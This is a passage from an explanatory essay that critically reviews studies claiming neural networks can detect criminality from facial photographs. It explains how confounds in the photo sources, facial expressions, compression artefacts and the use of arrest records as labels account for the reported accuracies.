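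Pose affects the angle too. The tip of the nose is perhaps 20 millimetres in front of the mouth, so tilting the head back by 5 degrees moves the tip up by about 1.7 millimetres in the picture. This reduces the angle from 71.1 degrees to about 68.5, with no change in anatomy or expression.

Bergstrom and West expected more smiles among the professionals because men on company websites and professional profiles usually appear in pictures that they, or someone acting for them, chose to make a good impression, while nobody chooses a police photograph for that purpose. They concluded that the program was detecting which set a photograph came from, largely from a frown or a smile. They also raised the possibility that it had learned which faces get people convicted.

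To see whether the two groups' expressions differed, Bergstrom and West could check only the six sample photographs that Wu and Zhang published. The three "criminals" were frowning or scowling and the three "non-criminals" were smiling faintly, but six pictures could be unrepresentative. The composite faces are better evidence, since each blends a whole group. Wu and Zhang had found the composites "hardly distinguishable", but Bergstrom and West thought the "criminal" ones were clearly frowning and the "non-criminal" ones smiling. A faint smile should remain visible in an average of more than a thousand faces only if many of the men were smiling or a smaller number were smiling broadly.

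The measurements also partly support the smile explanation. Both mouth measurements have much larger standardised differences than the distance between the eyes, which a smile should hardly affect. But the Hellinger distance for the eyes is nearly as large as for the lip, so the two distributions must differ in shape even though their averages are close. A smile doesn't explain that, but differences in pose might, since turning the head makes the eyes look closer together.

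The average differences in the mouth do not account for the full 89.5 per cent accuracy either. If the measurements follow bell curves and the groups are equal in size, the nose–mouth angle alone would classify about 64 per cent of the men correctly. Adding lip curvature would raise this to about 69 per cent if the two were independent. These figures understate how much expression could contribute, because it also changes the cheeks, eyelids and brows. Even so, pose, retouching, age, region and social class could account for much of the gap between 69 and 89.5 per cent.

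The most direct test would be a cue-only baseline, in which researchers measure each man's expression with separate software and see how well that alone predicts the labels. Wu and Zhang reported no such test, and outsiders could not run it on photographs that the police had supplied in confidence.

### The supposed variety of criminal faces

Wu and Zhang considered their most important discovery a "law of normality": the faces of law-abiding men resemble one another more than the faces of criminals do. They linked each photograph to similar ones and measured the distance between two faces as the shortest path through these links. The average distance was largest between two "criminals", smaller between a "criminal" and a "non-criminal", and smallest between two "non-criminals". They pictured the law-abiding faces as a compact core, with the criminal faces spread around it.

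Another possible explanation is where the photographs came from. The "criminal" set combined pictures from the national ministry, several provinces and a city, whose photographers may have worked in different ways. Firms tend to want much the same pleasant expression in staff portraits, so website portraits could look more alike even when they come from many firms. Wu and Zhang did not compare how much the faces varied within each police source, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

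Wu and Zhang also grouped the faces into four "criminal" subtypes and three "non-criminal" ones, and made a composite face for each. Fifty Chinese students judged whether each composite looked criminal, and their answers appeared to agree with the labels. Bergstrom and West thought the difference between smiling and not smiling was even clearer in these composites than in the overall ones. If they were right, the students could have agreed with the classifier because both were responding to expression.

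### Evidence from other photographs

Several studies of other people make the smile explanation more plausible, although none of them can show what the 2016 programs learned.

*Developing cognitive models of facial first impressions*, from the Australian research centre CCD, summarises a 2017 study by Sutherland, Young and Rhodes. In the study, a person's emotional expression affected first impressions as much as their identity did. The angle of the photograph had only a minor effect, although it interacted with emotion.

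Asking people to keep a neutral face may not solve the problem. Flowe (2012), in *Do Characteristics of Faces That Convey Trustworthiness and Dominance Underlie Perceptions of Criminality?*, used photographs with neutral expressions and controlled backgrounds, clothing and camera distance. For men, ratings of trustworthiness had a correlation of −0.76 with ratings of criminality and −0.71 with ratings of anger. For women, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.52. Some neutral faces evidently look angrier than others, perhaps because of anatomy or because the person was slightly tense.

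The kind of photograph can also make enough of a difference to matter. In the mug-shot half of the celebrity experiment by Rule and colleagues, the trustworthiness ratings of the celebrities and the Nobel laureates differed by 2.10 standard deviations. If the ratings followed bell curves, a program using only each man's average rating could separate the two groups with about 85 per cent accuracy. Wu and Zhang's police pictures were not mug shots, so the effect in their collection was probably smaller.

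Rule and colleagues also had people rate how happy the soldiers in their other experiment looked. The convicted and the decorated men got almost identical ratings, which may be why they looked about equally trustworthy, although the samples were small.

Sheldon, Corcoran and Trent (2021), in *The face of crime*, tested apparent happiness directly. In their first study, people judged photographs of matched controls and of men and women who were later convicted of crimes. The second study compared Catholic priests later convicted of sexual offences with the priests who replaced them in their parishes. Observers could tell the groups apart in both studies, partly because the convicted people looked less happy.

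The results support Bergstrom and West's view that expression is the useful cue. They give less support to the view that the cue is only an artefact, because the photographs predate the convictions and everyone pictured was a priest. Sheldon and colleagues interpret a happy expression as an honest signal of character. But if the pictures of offenders came from news reports, an editor may have picked unsmiling ones. A replacement priest's portrait may also be more recent than his predecessor's, and portrait customs change. Even if Sheldon and colleagues are right, the signal is an expression that anyone can put on, not the facial structure that Wu and Zhang thought they were measuring.

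Software can detect facial expression even when all the pictures come from the police. In the conference poster *Criminal Offenders' Perceived and Actual Criminal Severity are Mediated by Happiness in Mugshots*, Brandenburg, Albohn and Adams (2022) used a computer program to measure emotion in mugshots. People assumed that offenders who looked happier and less angry had committed less serious crimes. If expression differed between two sets of portraits, a network trained to separate them could easily use it.

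### Wu and Zhang's reply

In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov traced the history of physiognomy and argued that scientists who used deep learning to predict criminality were continuing a tradition of scientific racism. They also considered the models deeply flawed. The history is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but the case against the 89.5 per cent figure rests on the photographs.

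Wu and Zhang published a reply in 2017, and Bergstrom and West printed a letter from them below the case study. In the letter, they object to name-calling and say they only wanted to know whether a machine could learn humanlike social perceptions of faces. They say they picked criminality as a convenient test case and regret the choice. This explanation fits poorly with their paper, which presents the results as evidence about who is a criminal. To teach a machine human first impressions, they would have needed to label the faces using people's ratings instead of convictions.

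Wu and Zhang's reply is convincing on two points, shirt collars and overfitting. Some readers had noticed that men in the "non-criminal" samples wore white-collared shirts, and suspected that the programs had used the collars. Wu and Zhang answered that they had cropped the portraits to the face before training and printed the full versions only as illustrations. The original paper supports them, since it describes a crop of the face and upper neck. Bergstrom and West had assumed the collars were cropped out and never made the objection. They also agreed that overfitting was probably not the problem.

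Wu and Zhang wrote that they had controlled for smiling and sadness but not for very faint expressions. They and their students didn't see smiles in the "non-criminal" composites, but thought these faces looked more relaxed and the "criminal" ones more strained. They suggested that people from different cultures might perceive the faces differently, a suggestion Bergstrom and West found intriguing.

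The disagreement over smiling matters less than it seems, because being relaxed is also temporary. A man may be relaxed in front of his firm's photographer and tense in a government office. If the programs detected that difference, they were still responding to the circumstances in which the photographs were taken.

Wu and Zhang say in the letter that, as far as they knew, the police pictures were government-issued photographs like those on an American driving licence. Most of the others were official portraits that organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken for their websites. Wu and Zhang offered this as proof that the pictures weren't selfies. It also confirms that the two classes came from photographers with different aims, since an estate agency wants its staff to look approachable and a licensing office has no reason to care.

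Wu and Zhang apologised for not controlling for social class. They had no information about the men's status because of the confidentiality agreement, and guessed that accuracy would fall if they could match the groups by class. Class probably wasn't the whole explanation. Suppose no "criminal" had a degree, and a program that could detect degrees perfectly from faces labelled everyone without one "criminal". It would be right about all 730 "criminals" and about half of the "non-criminals", those with degrees, which is 70 per cent accuracy. Occupation and income could raise accuracy further if they affected grooming, weight or how weathered the men's skin was.

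Finally, they agreed that "criminality" belonged in quotation marks and that they should have warned readers about possible biases in the data. They called it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as the truth about who is a criminal. This concession is more damaging than the one about class, because better-matched photographs would not fix the problem.

### The base-rate calculation

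Wu and Zhang's reply also contains a calculation of what a positive result would mean in the general population. They took the hit rate *t* as 0.89, the false-alarm rate *f* as 0.07 and the base rate *b*, the share of criminals in the population, as 0.0036. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged man is a criminal is

*tb* / [*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)] = 0.0032 / (0.0032 + 0.0697) = 4.39 per cent.

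A population of 100,000 would include 360 criminals, and the classifier would flag about 320 of them. It would also flag about 6,975 of the other 99,640 people, so more than 95 per cent of those it flagged would be innocent.

The hit rate of 89.51 per cent is probably a little too high, because the paper gives that figure as the overall accuracy. With 730 "criminals", 1,126 "non-criminals" and a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent, that accuracy implies a hit rate of about 84 per cent. Using this lower rate reduces the final answer only from 4.39 to about 4.2 per cent.

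The calculation is a sound warning against using such a program on the public, but it assumes that the program can recognise criminals. A flagged man would be about 12 times as likely to be a criminal as a man chosen at random (4.39 per cent compared with 0.36). That increase comes almost entirely from the ratio of the hit rate, *t*, to the false-alarm rate, *f*. Wu and Zhang measured *t* as the share of police pictures that the program flagged, and *f* as the share of web pictures that it flagged.

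In practice, a police force would probably run the program on pictures from one source, such as driving licences. Suppose that the program responds only to the kind of photograph, and flags 89 per cent of licence pictures because they resemble the police set. It would then flag 89 per cent of the criminals and 89 per cent of everyone else. With both rates equal to 0.89, the formula gives

0.89*b* / [0.89*b* + 0.89(1 − *b*)] = *b*,

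or 0.36 per cent. In a population of 100,000, the program would flag 89,000 people, about 320 of them criminals, and a flagged man would be no more likely to be a criminal than anyone else. The 2016 experiment is compatible with this outcome as well as with the 4.39 per cent, because it included no police pictures of "non-criminals" and no web portraits of "criminals".

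## Mugshots against research photographs: the 97 per cent result of 2020

Wu and Zhang used identity photographs for both groups, but Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall compared mugshots with faces from research collections. Hashemi and Hall's best program was 97 per cent accurate. They published the result in the Journal of Big Data in 2020, as *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, and retracted it later that year.

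### Two sets of 5,000 faces

Hashemi and Hall wanted to know whether a machine could learn the distinction Lombroso believed he had found. For the "criminal" class, they started with 8,401 greyscale mugshots from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurement standards and test data. A face-finding program selected the front views and cropped them to the face, and the researchers deleted its mistakes by hand. That left 5,000 images, 4,796 of men and 204 of women.

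The "non-criminal" class came from 39,713 colour images in five research collections. Hashemi and Hall cropped these in the same way and converted them to greyscale. They deleted images of children, elderly people and anyone whose expression was not neutral, which left another 5,000 images, 3,727 of men and 1,273 of women. They then resized every image in both classes to 128 by 128 pixels.

They did not sort the mugshots by expression in this way, and described them as already neutral. That description is doubtful, because Keegan (2023), in *Special Database 18*, an article for the news site The Markup, describes bandages, black eyes, fresh wounds and a crying woman among the NIST pictures.

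Hashemi and Hall trained two neural networks. One, a plain network, connected every pixel to each of the 512 units in its first layer. The other, a convolutional network, passed 3-by-3-pixel filters across the whole image, so it could detect the same pattern wherever it occurred. They tested both by ten-fold cross-validation, then repeated the experiment using only the images of men.

| Network and images | "Criminals" missed | "Non-criminals" flagged | Accuracy (per cent) |
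|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, everyone | 142 of 5,023 | 192 of 4,977 | 96.7 |
| Plain, everyone | 508 of 5,023 | 604 of 4,977 | 88.9 |
| Convolutional, men only | 116 of 4,810 | 261 of 3,713 | 95.6 |
| Plain, men only | 387 of 4,810 | 555 of 3,713 | 88.9 |

The class sizes in these results differ slightly from those given elsewhere in the paper, but not enough to matter. The paper attributes the convolutional network's lead to its design, which suits images. But that design helps a network detect blur or grain as much as eyebrows, so the lead doesn't show that the network was relying on facial features.

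They also published pictures of what two of the network's filters responded to, and concluded that the network used the shape of the face, the eyebrows, the top of the eye, the pupils, the nostrils and the lips. A filter that responds to edges would outline most of these in any photograph of a face. The pictures don't show which of the outlines, if any, affected how the network classified the photograph.

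### Rerunning the experiment with men

Women made up 25 per cent of the "non-criminals" and 4 per cent of the "criminals". A program that labelled every man "criminal" and every woman "non-criminal" would therefore be right 60.7 per cent of the time. Hashemi and Hall ran the men-only experiment to check for this. Accuracy hardly changed, so they concluded that gender had not biased the classifier.

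The rerun shows that the network could classify the photographs without using gender, but not that it ignored gender when women were included. By the reported percentages, the network trained on everyone labelled about 13 per cent of the women in the mugshots "non-criminal", compared with 2.4 per cent of the men. Among the research photographs, it labelled about 1.8 per cent of the women "criminal", compared with 4.5 per cent of the men. In both classes it labelled women "non-criminal" more often than men, as one would expect if it made some use of gender.

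The rerun did not address a larger problem, the source confound. Every photograph of a man labelled "criminal" still came from the NIST set, and every other photograph came from a research collection.

Hashemi and Hall knew that the sources differed in camera, lighting, angle, distance, background and resolution. They wrote that these differences, "though negligible in majority of cases, might have slightly contributed" to the classifier's training. They also warned that the accuracy might not carry over to other photographs. Yet they called the 97 per cent a "clear indicator" that criminals and non-criminals can be told apart by their faces. They reported no measurement of how much the differences between the sources contributed.

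### Traces that survive resizing

Bowyer and colleagues went through the descriptions of the images and found several differences that matched the labels perfectly.

| | "Criminal" images | "Non-criminal" images |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One NIST database | Five research collections |
| Subject in front of the camera | A printed photograph | A living person |
| Camera | One Kodak model | Various |
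| File format | PNG | JPEG |
| Original colour | Greyscale | Colour, converted later |

Resizing all the images to 128 pixels makes these differences harder to see but doesn't remove them.

A photograph of a print records the print's grain, softness and limited range of tones as well as the face. The database guide, *NIST Special Database 18* (Watson and Flanagan, 2016), reports that the NIST team set the lights so that test charts running from black to white came out at 38 to 255, on a scale where 0 is black and 255 is white. The darkest parts of a scanned mugshot should therefore be around 38, whereas the pupils and nostrils in an ordinary digital photograph can be much darker. This difference should survive resizing especially well, because the method Hashemi and Hall used averages neighbouring pixels, and an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. Their only later brightness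 adjustment was to divide every pixel by 255, so the lower limit would have remained, at about 0.15.

File format also leaves traces. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the strength of each pattern. According to *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (2020), this leaves characteristic edges between the blocks and changes the distribution of the pattern strengths. PNG stores every pixel exactly. If a JPEG image of a face is reduced from 256 pixels wide to 128, the block edges end up four pixels apart instead of eight. Stronger reductions blur the edges together, but the image may still lack fine detail that the rounding removed.

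Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, showed that networks can learn this difference even from resized images. They trained networks to detect AI-generated pictures, using a public dataset in which the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are PNG files. One of these networks correctly classified 80.5 per cent of a set of uncompressed photographs of real faces. Light JPEG compression of the same photographs raised this to 94.8 per cent, and heavy compression raised it to 100 per cent. The pictures were shrunk from 1,024 pixels to 224 before the network received them, a greater reduction than many of the faces in Hashemi and Hall's study would have needed.

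Converting colour photographs to greyscale could also leave a trace. Software usually does this by adding fixed proportions of red, green and blue. Black-and-white film has its own sensitivity to each colour, so it may make lips or skin lighter or darker than the software would. Averaging neighbouring pixels largely preserves this difference in tone.

The original size of the faces is another possible cue, although the two sets overlapped in size. The smallest mugshot crop was 238 pixels across, so every mugshot was shrunk to about half its width or less. The smallest research face was 87 pixels across and had to be enlarged by nearly half. Enlarging a picture adds pixels but no detail, which makes it unusually smooth. Because no mugshot was enlarged, a network could correctly label any face with that smoothness "non-criminal".

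Bowyer and colleagues also mention the faint noise pattern left by an individual camera's sensor, which forensic analysts use to identify cameras. The classifier seems less likely to have used this pattern, because cropping and resizing would move it to a different place in each image. Grain, sharpness and tone would be easier to use.

A network can recognise an image's source even when the network or the image is small. In Liu and He's experiments, a network identified the source 78.4 per cent of the time from images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. With larger images, a network with only about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 per cent. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent. The convolutional network that Hashemi and Hall describe would have had about a million parameters.

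Bowyer and colleagues thought it "infinitely more likely" that the network used only differences unrelated to facial structure than that it had learned what criminals look like. This slightly overstates the case, since the network could also have used real differences between the people, such as sex or injuries. But the two sets of photographs differed in so many ways that the 97 per cent result is not evidence that criminals have a distinctive facial structure.

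### More mugshots than the database contains

The number of mugshots is also hard to explain. Hashemi and Hall cite NIST's Special Database 18, which NIST says contains 3,248 images of 1,573 people, 78 of them female. But they started with 8,401 images and ended with 5,000 front views, including 204 of women.

Watson and Flanagan's guide makes it possible to work out how many front views the database could contain. It lists 1,268 people with one side view and 89 with at least two, which makes at least

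1,268 + 2 × 89 = 1,446

side views. That leaves at most 1,802 front views, little more than a third of the number that Hashemi and Hall report.

Bowyer and colleagues noted the mismatch in the totals but could not explain it. Some of the mugshots may have come from another collection, in which case the details of NIST's scanning would not apply to all of them. Or the set may have contained copies. If each mugshot appeared about three times, a random split into ten parts would leave about 99 per cent of the test mugshots with at least one copy in the training set. The network could then have classified many of them by memorising their copies, though nothing in the paper shows that this happened.

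A milder version of the problem is more likely. The NIST database has two or more front views of 131 people, and face-recognition collections usually include several pictures of each person. Hashemi and Hall don't mention keeping each person's pictures together when splitting the data, so some people may have appeared in both training and testing, which would make the test easier.

### Volunteers labelled as criminals

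Bowyer and colleagues built their own classifier to show how little a high score proves. They labelled 1,721 front-view mugshots from the NIST database "criminal" and 1,721 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs, "non-criminal".

They used a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), an older and simpler method than a neural network. It divides an image of 128 by 128 pixels into 256 small squares and measures how strongly the edges in each square run in each of ten directions. It then adjusts these measurements for contrast in overlapping groups of four squares. There are 15 × 15 groups with 40 measurements each, so every face becomes a list of 9,000 numbers.

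Bowyer and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 60 per cent of the images and tested it on the rest. It was 95.86 per cent accurate, making about 57 mistakes in roughly 1,377 test images, although the researchers had not tried to measure anything about criminality.

They then applied the trained classifier to 689 front-view photographs of volunteers from a third collection, FERET, after converting the images to greyscale and resizing them. Few if any of the volunteers were likely to have criminal convictions, but the classifier labelled about 434 of them, or 63 per cent, "criminal". At the error rate from the first test, it would have labelled about 29 that way.

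The likely reason is that the volunteers posed facing the camera, so their pictures looked more like mugshots than news photographs. If the classifier had been detecting criminality in faces, changing the source of the pictures should not have made it label most of the volunteers as criminals.

Bowyer and colleagues used a different classifier from the 2020 study and a different collection of "non-criminal" photographs. These were news photographs, which vary in pose and expression, so they may have been easier to separate from mugshots than Hashemi and Hall's selected neutral faces. The experiment therefore can't show what the 2020 network learned, but it shows that a simple program can achieve a similar score by recognising the source of the photographs. HOG mostly ignores absolute brightness, so the scanner's limited range of greys was not the only usable cue.

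### Five photographs from one life

Bowyer and colleagues also argue that no dataset, however carefully made, could support a general criminality classifier, because the label makes no sense. They imagine five photographs of one person. In photograph A, the person has never thought of committing a crime. In B, they have decided to commit one, and in C they have committed it but are still free. In D, they have been convicted and are serving a sentence, and in E they have been released.

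A researcher has to decide which photographs to label "criminal", and each choice implies something about faces.

| Photographs labelled "criminal" | What the face would have to show |
|---|---|
| A to E | That the person was born to be a criminal |
| B to E | That the person has formed the intention |
| C to E | That the person has committed the crime |
| D and E | That a court has convicted the person |

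The last choice raises the further question of whether release reverses the change. Bowyer and colleagues consider none of these beliefs plausible.

Their second example is the law, which varies by place and time. Using marijuana was a crime under US federal law, but when they wrote, about fifteen states had decriminalised recreational use, so someone could use it in two states and be a criminal under the law of only one. Marital rape became a crime across the United States between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, so the correct label for the same face could also depend on the year.

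These examples are a strong argument against a fixed facial sign of criminality, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that a photograph can help predict a conviction. A researcher could label all five photographs "convicted of burglary in Ohio at some point in life", which has a clear meaning. Predicting that label better than chance doesn't require the crime to leave a mark on the face, only that some visible trait be more common among people who are convicted.

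Sex is one example. About 95 per cent of the people in the NIST database are male. Suppose a program had to separate them from an equal number of people drawn at random from the public, half of them men. It could label every man "arrested" and every woman "not arrested", and would correctly classify about 95 per cent of the database group and 50 per cent of the public group, or 72.5 per cent overall. The link between appearance and arrest would be real, but it would not help identify which men had committed a crime.

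Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge a possible biological link, fetal alcohol spectrum disorders, which can cause both an unusual facial appearance and antisocial behaviour. But they point out that the vast majority of criminals have no such condition, so a classifier could not identify criminals in general this way. Royer's low but above-chance result with photographs from a common source is also compatible with a weak link between conviction and appearance, but doesn't establish one.

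The thought experiment therefore rules out less than Bowyer and colleagues claim when they call any useful general solution impossible. To make a meaningful claim, a researcher would still have to specify the offence, the place, the time and whether the label means arrest, conviction or guilt, and Hashemi and Hall specified none of these.

### Arrest as a label for crime

A US mugshot records only an arrest. Bowyer and colleagues searched the NIST database's documentation for the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of them. A NIST spokesman told Keegan that the FBI had supplied the pictures in the 1990s and confirmed that everyone in them was dead and had a "criminal record". When Keegan asked whether such a record meant a conviction or only an arrest, the spokesman referred the question to the FBI.

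Keegan also found that 175 of the people were minors when police photographed them, including two 12-year-olds. NIST then paused distribution to remove the minors' pictures. The criminologist Sarah Lageson told Keegan that a mugshot is "a reflection of who a police officer has decided to arrest".

Convictions would be a better label, but still imperfect. Bowyer and colleagues cite figures showing that about 95 per cent of US convictions follow a plea deal, and that 15 per cent of people later exonerated had pleaded guilty. Among those exonerated of drug crimes, 66 per cent had pleaded guilty.

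Arrest records also leave out many people who committed crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) studied violent crimes that police recorded in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. The share that led to an arrest varied widely by place and type of offence. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Much of that gap arose because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of the offenders were Black.

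Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. The direction of the bias in arrest data can therefore vary by crime. If two groups commit crimes at the same rate but police catch twice as many offenders from one, that group will appear twice as often in the mugshots, and a classifier could learn to flag its members.

Wrong labels also make the 97 per cent figure suspicious. Let *e*₁ be the share of mugshots that show people who committed no crime, and *e*₂ the share of "non-criminal" photographs that show people who did. A perfect detector of crime would disagree with all these labels. With two classes of equal size, its measured accuracy would be

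1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂) / 2.

If 10 per cent of the people in the mugshots were innocent and 10 per cent of the people in the research photographs had committed a crime, a perfect detector of criminals would match the labels 90 per cent of the time. For it to match them 96.7 per cent of the time, as the convolutional network did, the two shares could add up to no more than 6.6 per cent. That is hard to believe if "criminal" includes anyone who has ever broken a criminal law. The network probably matched the labels more often than a perfect detector would have, which is easy to explain if it was recognising mugshots.

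### A retraction over ethics approval

The *Retraction Note* (2020) gives one reason for withdrawing the article: Hashemi and Hall had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using human biometric data. Both agreed to the retraction. The reason is serious because people under arrest don't choose to be photographed and hadn't agreed to this use of their pictures.

But the note doesn't mention the different sources, the number of mugshots or the use of arrest as a label for criminality. Someone who reads only the note could conclude that the study had found a real effect but lacked the proper permission. Another team could obtain ethics approval, repeat the design and report 97 per cent again. The rule that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for journals would have excluded the study because of its sources.

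The journal has kept the article online under the heading "RETRACTED ARTICLE". The caption to the pictures of the filters still describes them as showing "facial features" in a "criminal" and a "non-criminal" face.

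## The Harrisburg announcement and the criminality classifiers that followed

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that could supposedly predict from a photo of someone's face whether they were likely to become a criminal. Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be* (2020) reprints the opening of the press release, in which the university claimed "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias". Jonathan Korn, a doctoral student and former New York police officer, developed the software with two professors, Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian. The university said Springer Nature would publish their paper, *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*, in a book series.

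Biometric Update's *Biometric software that allegedly predicts criminals based on their face* quotes Ashby as saying that the researchers wanted to produce tools for crime prevention, law enforcement and the military, and that their next step was to find "strategic partners".

### Removal, open letter and rejection

The announcement soon attracted ridicule on Twitter. According to Vice's *University Deletes Press Release Promising 'Bias-Free' Criminal Detecting Algorithm*, the university deleted its tweet about the software and then the press release. Ashby told Vice that a new release would give details of the research and address the concerns. VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures* reports that the university issued a new release identical to the old one.

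On 23 June a group of scholars called the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter to Springer. It had more than 1,000 signatures when VentureBeat reported on it, and 1,700 by the time the BBC published *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias*. The signatories wanted Springer to withdraw the paper, condemn the use of criminal-justice statistics to predict criminality, and promise not to publish similar studies. The group says on its website, in *Who We Are*, that the problem is far from unique to the Harrisburg paper.

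Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper. It told VentureBeat on 25 June that the researchers had submitted the paper to a conference whose proceedings Springer was to publish. After peer review, the series editor decided on 16 June to reject it and told the researchers on 22 June. If these dates are right, the letter came too late to cause the rejection, although the criticism in May may have influenced it. Springer kept the reviews confidential, so outsiders don't know whether the reviewers objected to the photographs, the labels or something else.

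Outsiders could not examine the data either. Techdirt's *Harrisburg University Researchers Claim Their 'Unbiased' Facial Recognition Software Can Identify* (2020) complained that the press release did not link to any research documents. A director at Iris ID, a biometrics company, asked what data the researchers had used and how they knew who was a criminal. The earlier studies give reason to suspect that the two classes came from different sources, but nobody has shown that they did.

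Even the 80 per cent accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the size of each class, because a program that always gave the more common answer might do as well.

### Can criminal-justice data supply a neutral label?

The letter's main argument applies no matter where the photographs came from. Vice's *Over 1000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime* quotes the signatories as writing that arrest and court data "reflect who police choose to arrest, how judges choose to rule", and who receives a longer sentence. A program trained on these data will therefore learn those choices.

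The same problem affects any test for racial bias that uses these labels. Suppose two racial groups have 1,000 members each, and 100 people in each group have committed burglary. Police have arrested 60 of the burglars in one group, 30 in the other, and no innocent people. A program that flags exactly those 90 people matches the arrest labels perfectly in both groups, so its makers could report that it has no racial bias. But it flags 60 per cent of the burglars in one group and only 30 per cent in the other.

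Fogliato and colleagues make a similar point about the tools courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Trying to correct such a tool using only re-arrest data may increase its bias in predicting actual offences.

Audrey Beard, one of the letter's organisers, went further and told Vice that an unbiased system was impossible because criminal-justice data is "inherently racist". The letter also states that the legal system treats people of colour more harshly than comparable white people at every stage. Fogliato and colleagues found that police arrested white offenders at higher rates for some violent crimes. This finding supports the claim that arrest is not a neutral label better than it supports the claim that arrest is always biased in one direction.

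The opposing view is that researchers should answer flawed work with better data and open criticism. Harrisburg University said it supported academic freedom but that the research didn't necessarily reflect its views. Members of a biometrics trade association disliked the project but wanted to read the paper to check that they had understood it.

The earlier cases give this view some support. Bergstrom and West could identify the possible effect of smiling because Wu and Zhang had published their measurements and composite faces. Bowyer and colleagues learned about the mismatched sources from Hashemi and Hall's own article. Nobody could check the Harrisburg paper in the same way because it was unpublished.

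Better data could also improve some labels. Fogliato and colleagues recommend that designers of risk tools either account for differences in arrest rates or predict only the type of crime that concerns them. Either change would make a label more meaningful, but it wouldn't reveal which unarrested people had committed crimes. Open criticism also works only if later researchers read and understand it, and they have not always done so.

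### Eleven sources that never overlap

In *Pre-Trained Language Transformers are Universal Image Classifiers*, Goel, Sulaiman and colleagues (2022) reported an AUC of 0.99, an even better result than the 97 per cent study's. They took GPT-2, a neural network that had learned to predict the next word in a text, and trained it further to classify faces while keeping most of its layers unchanged.

They collected images from eleven sources and argued that this variety reduced bias. The table shows how many they used after discarding side views and other unsuitable images.

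| Source | Images used | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Smoking Gun, a website | 8,217 | "Criminal" |
| NIST mugshots | 1,512 | "Criminal" |
| Seven other sources of arrested or wanted people | 607 | "Criminal" |
| 10k US Adult Faces Database | 10,168 | "Non-criminal" |
| Flickr-Faces-HQ | 168 | "Non-criminal" |

No source supplied images for both classes, so a program that recognised all eleven sources could label every image correctly without using the face. Adding more sources would help only if some contributed to both classes. Most of the images also came from just two sources, with one website supplying 79 per cent of the "criminal" images and one database supplying 98 per cent of the others.

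Goel and colleagues converted the images to greyscale PNG files, cropped the faces with an oval mask and padded them to a common size. This processing, like that in the 2020 study, could leave traces of resizing, compression and the original camera. The padding could also add a cue if the original crops had different shapes in the two classes.

They also suggested that the knowledge of the world GPT-2 gained from training on text would help it avoid bias, but that knowledge doesn't prevent it from using a difference between cameras.

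In another experiment, Goel and colleagues encrypted the images so that people could no longer make out a face. The program still had an AUC of 0.98, and they thought this could allow police in different countries to share sensitive pictures. But secure encryption should hide everything about a picture except perhaps its size, so the program could score this well only if the encryption leaked information or something else revealed the class.

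The leaked information could include facial detail, so this test doesn't cleanly measure how well a program can do without the face. But broad features such as brightness or a blank border would probably survive weak encryption more easily than the shape of a nose. The result also undermines the privacy argument, because anyone who trained a similar program could sort the encrypted pictures into "criminal" and "non-criminal".

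Goel and colleagues discuss Lombroso's influence on theories of crime in their review of earlier work, but they do not discuss the objection that a classifier can score high because its photos come from different sources.

### Illinois prisoners and Brazilian students

Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection*, took their "criminal" faces from a public set of Illinois prison photographs. For the other class they cite a paper by Thomaz and Giraldi, whose images appear to be the FEI face database. That database contains 14 photographs of each of 200 people, taken against a white background in 2005 and 2006. Most of the people were students and staff at a Brazilian university. If this is the right database, the two classes differ in country, camera, setting and population.

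Alshahrani and colleagues sensibly warn that a network may learn features that have nothing to do with criminal behaviour. To address this, they divided each face into regions, such as the nose, the ear and the mouth, and trained programs on these regions as well as on whole faces. Their two best programs were 93 per cent accurate.

Dividing the face doesn't remove the source confound, because each piece still carries the photograph's lighting, sharpness and compression. It may also have made the test easier. The researchers treated each piece as a separate example and do not mention keeping pieces of the same face together, so a program might have been trained on a man's nose and then tested on his mouth.

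The 93 per cent is also for a different task from the one in earlier studies. The program had to name both the region and the class, for example "criminal nasal region", which seems to give ten possible answers and a 10 per cent chance of guessing correctly. A fully correct answer includes the right choice between "criminal" and "non-criminal", so accuracy on that choice alone must have been at least 93 per cent. The test was probably small, though. The researchers had 500 labelled images, and the results for individual categories are mostly multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests about ten test images in each.

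Accuracy was 89 per cent in greyscale, and Alshahrani and colleagues suggested that such a small drop could indicate less bias. But the experiments on identifying which dataset an image came from showed that greyscale images retain plenty of information about their source.

Their literature review shows how criticism can fail to influence later work. They cite Bowyer and colleagues' critique but describe it as demonstrating the potential of automated systems to identify "high-risk individuals", which is almost the opposite of its conclusion. They also summarise Hashemi and Hall's results without mentioning the retraction, although their own reference list includes the words "RETRACTED ARTICLE".

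### One source for both classes

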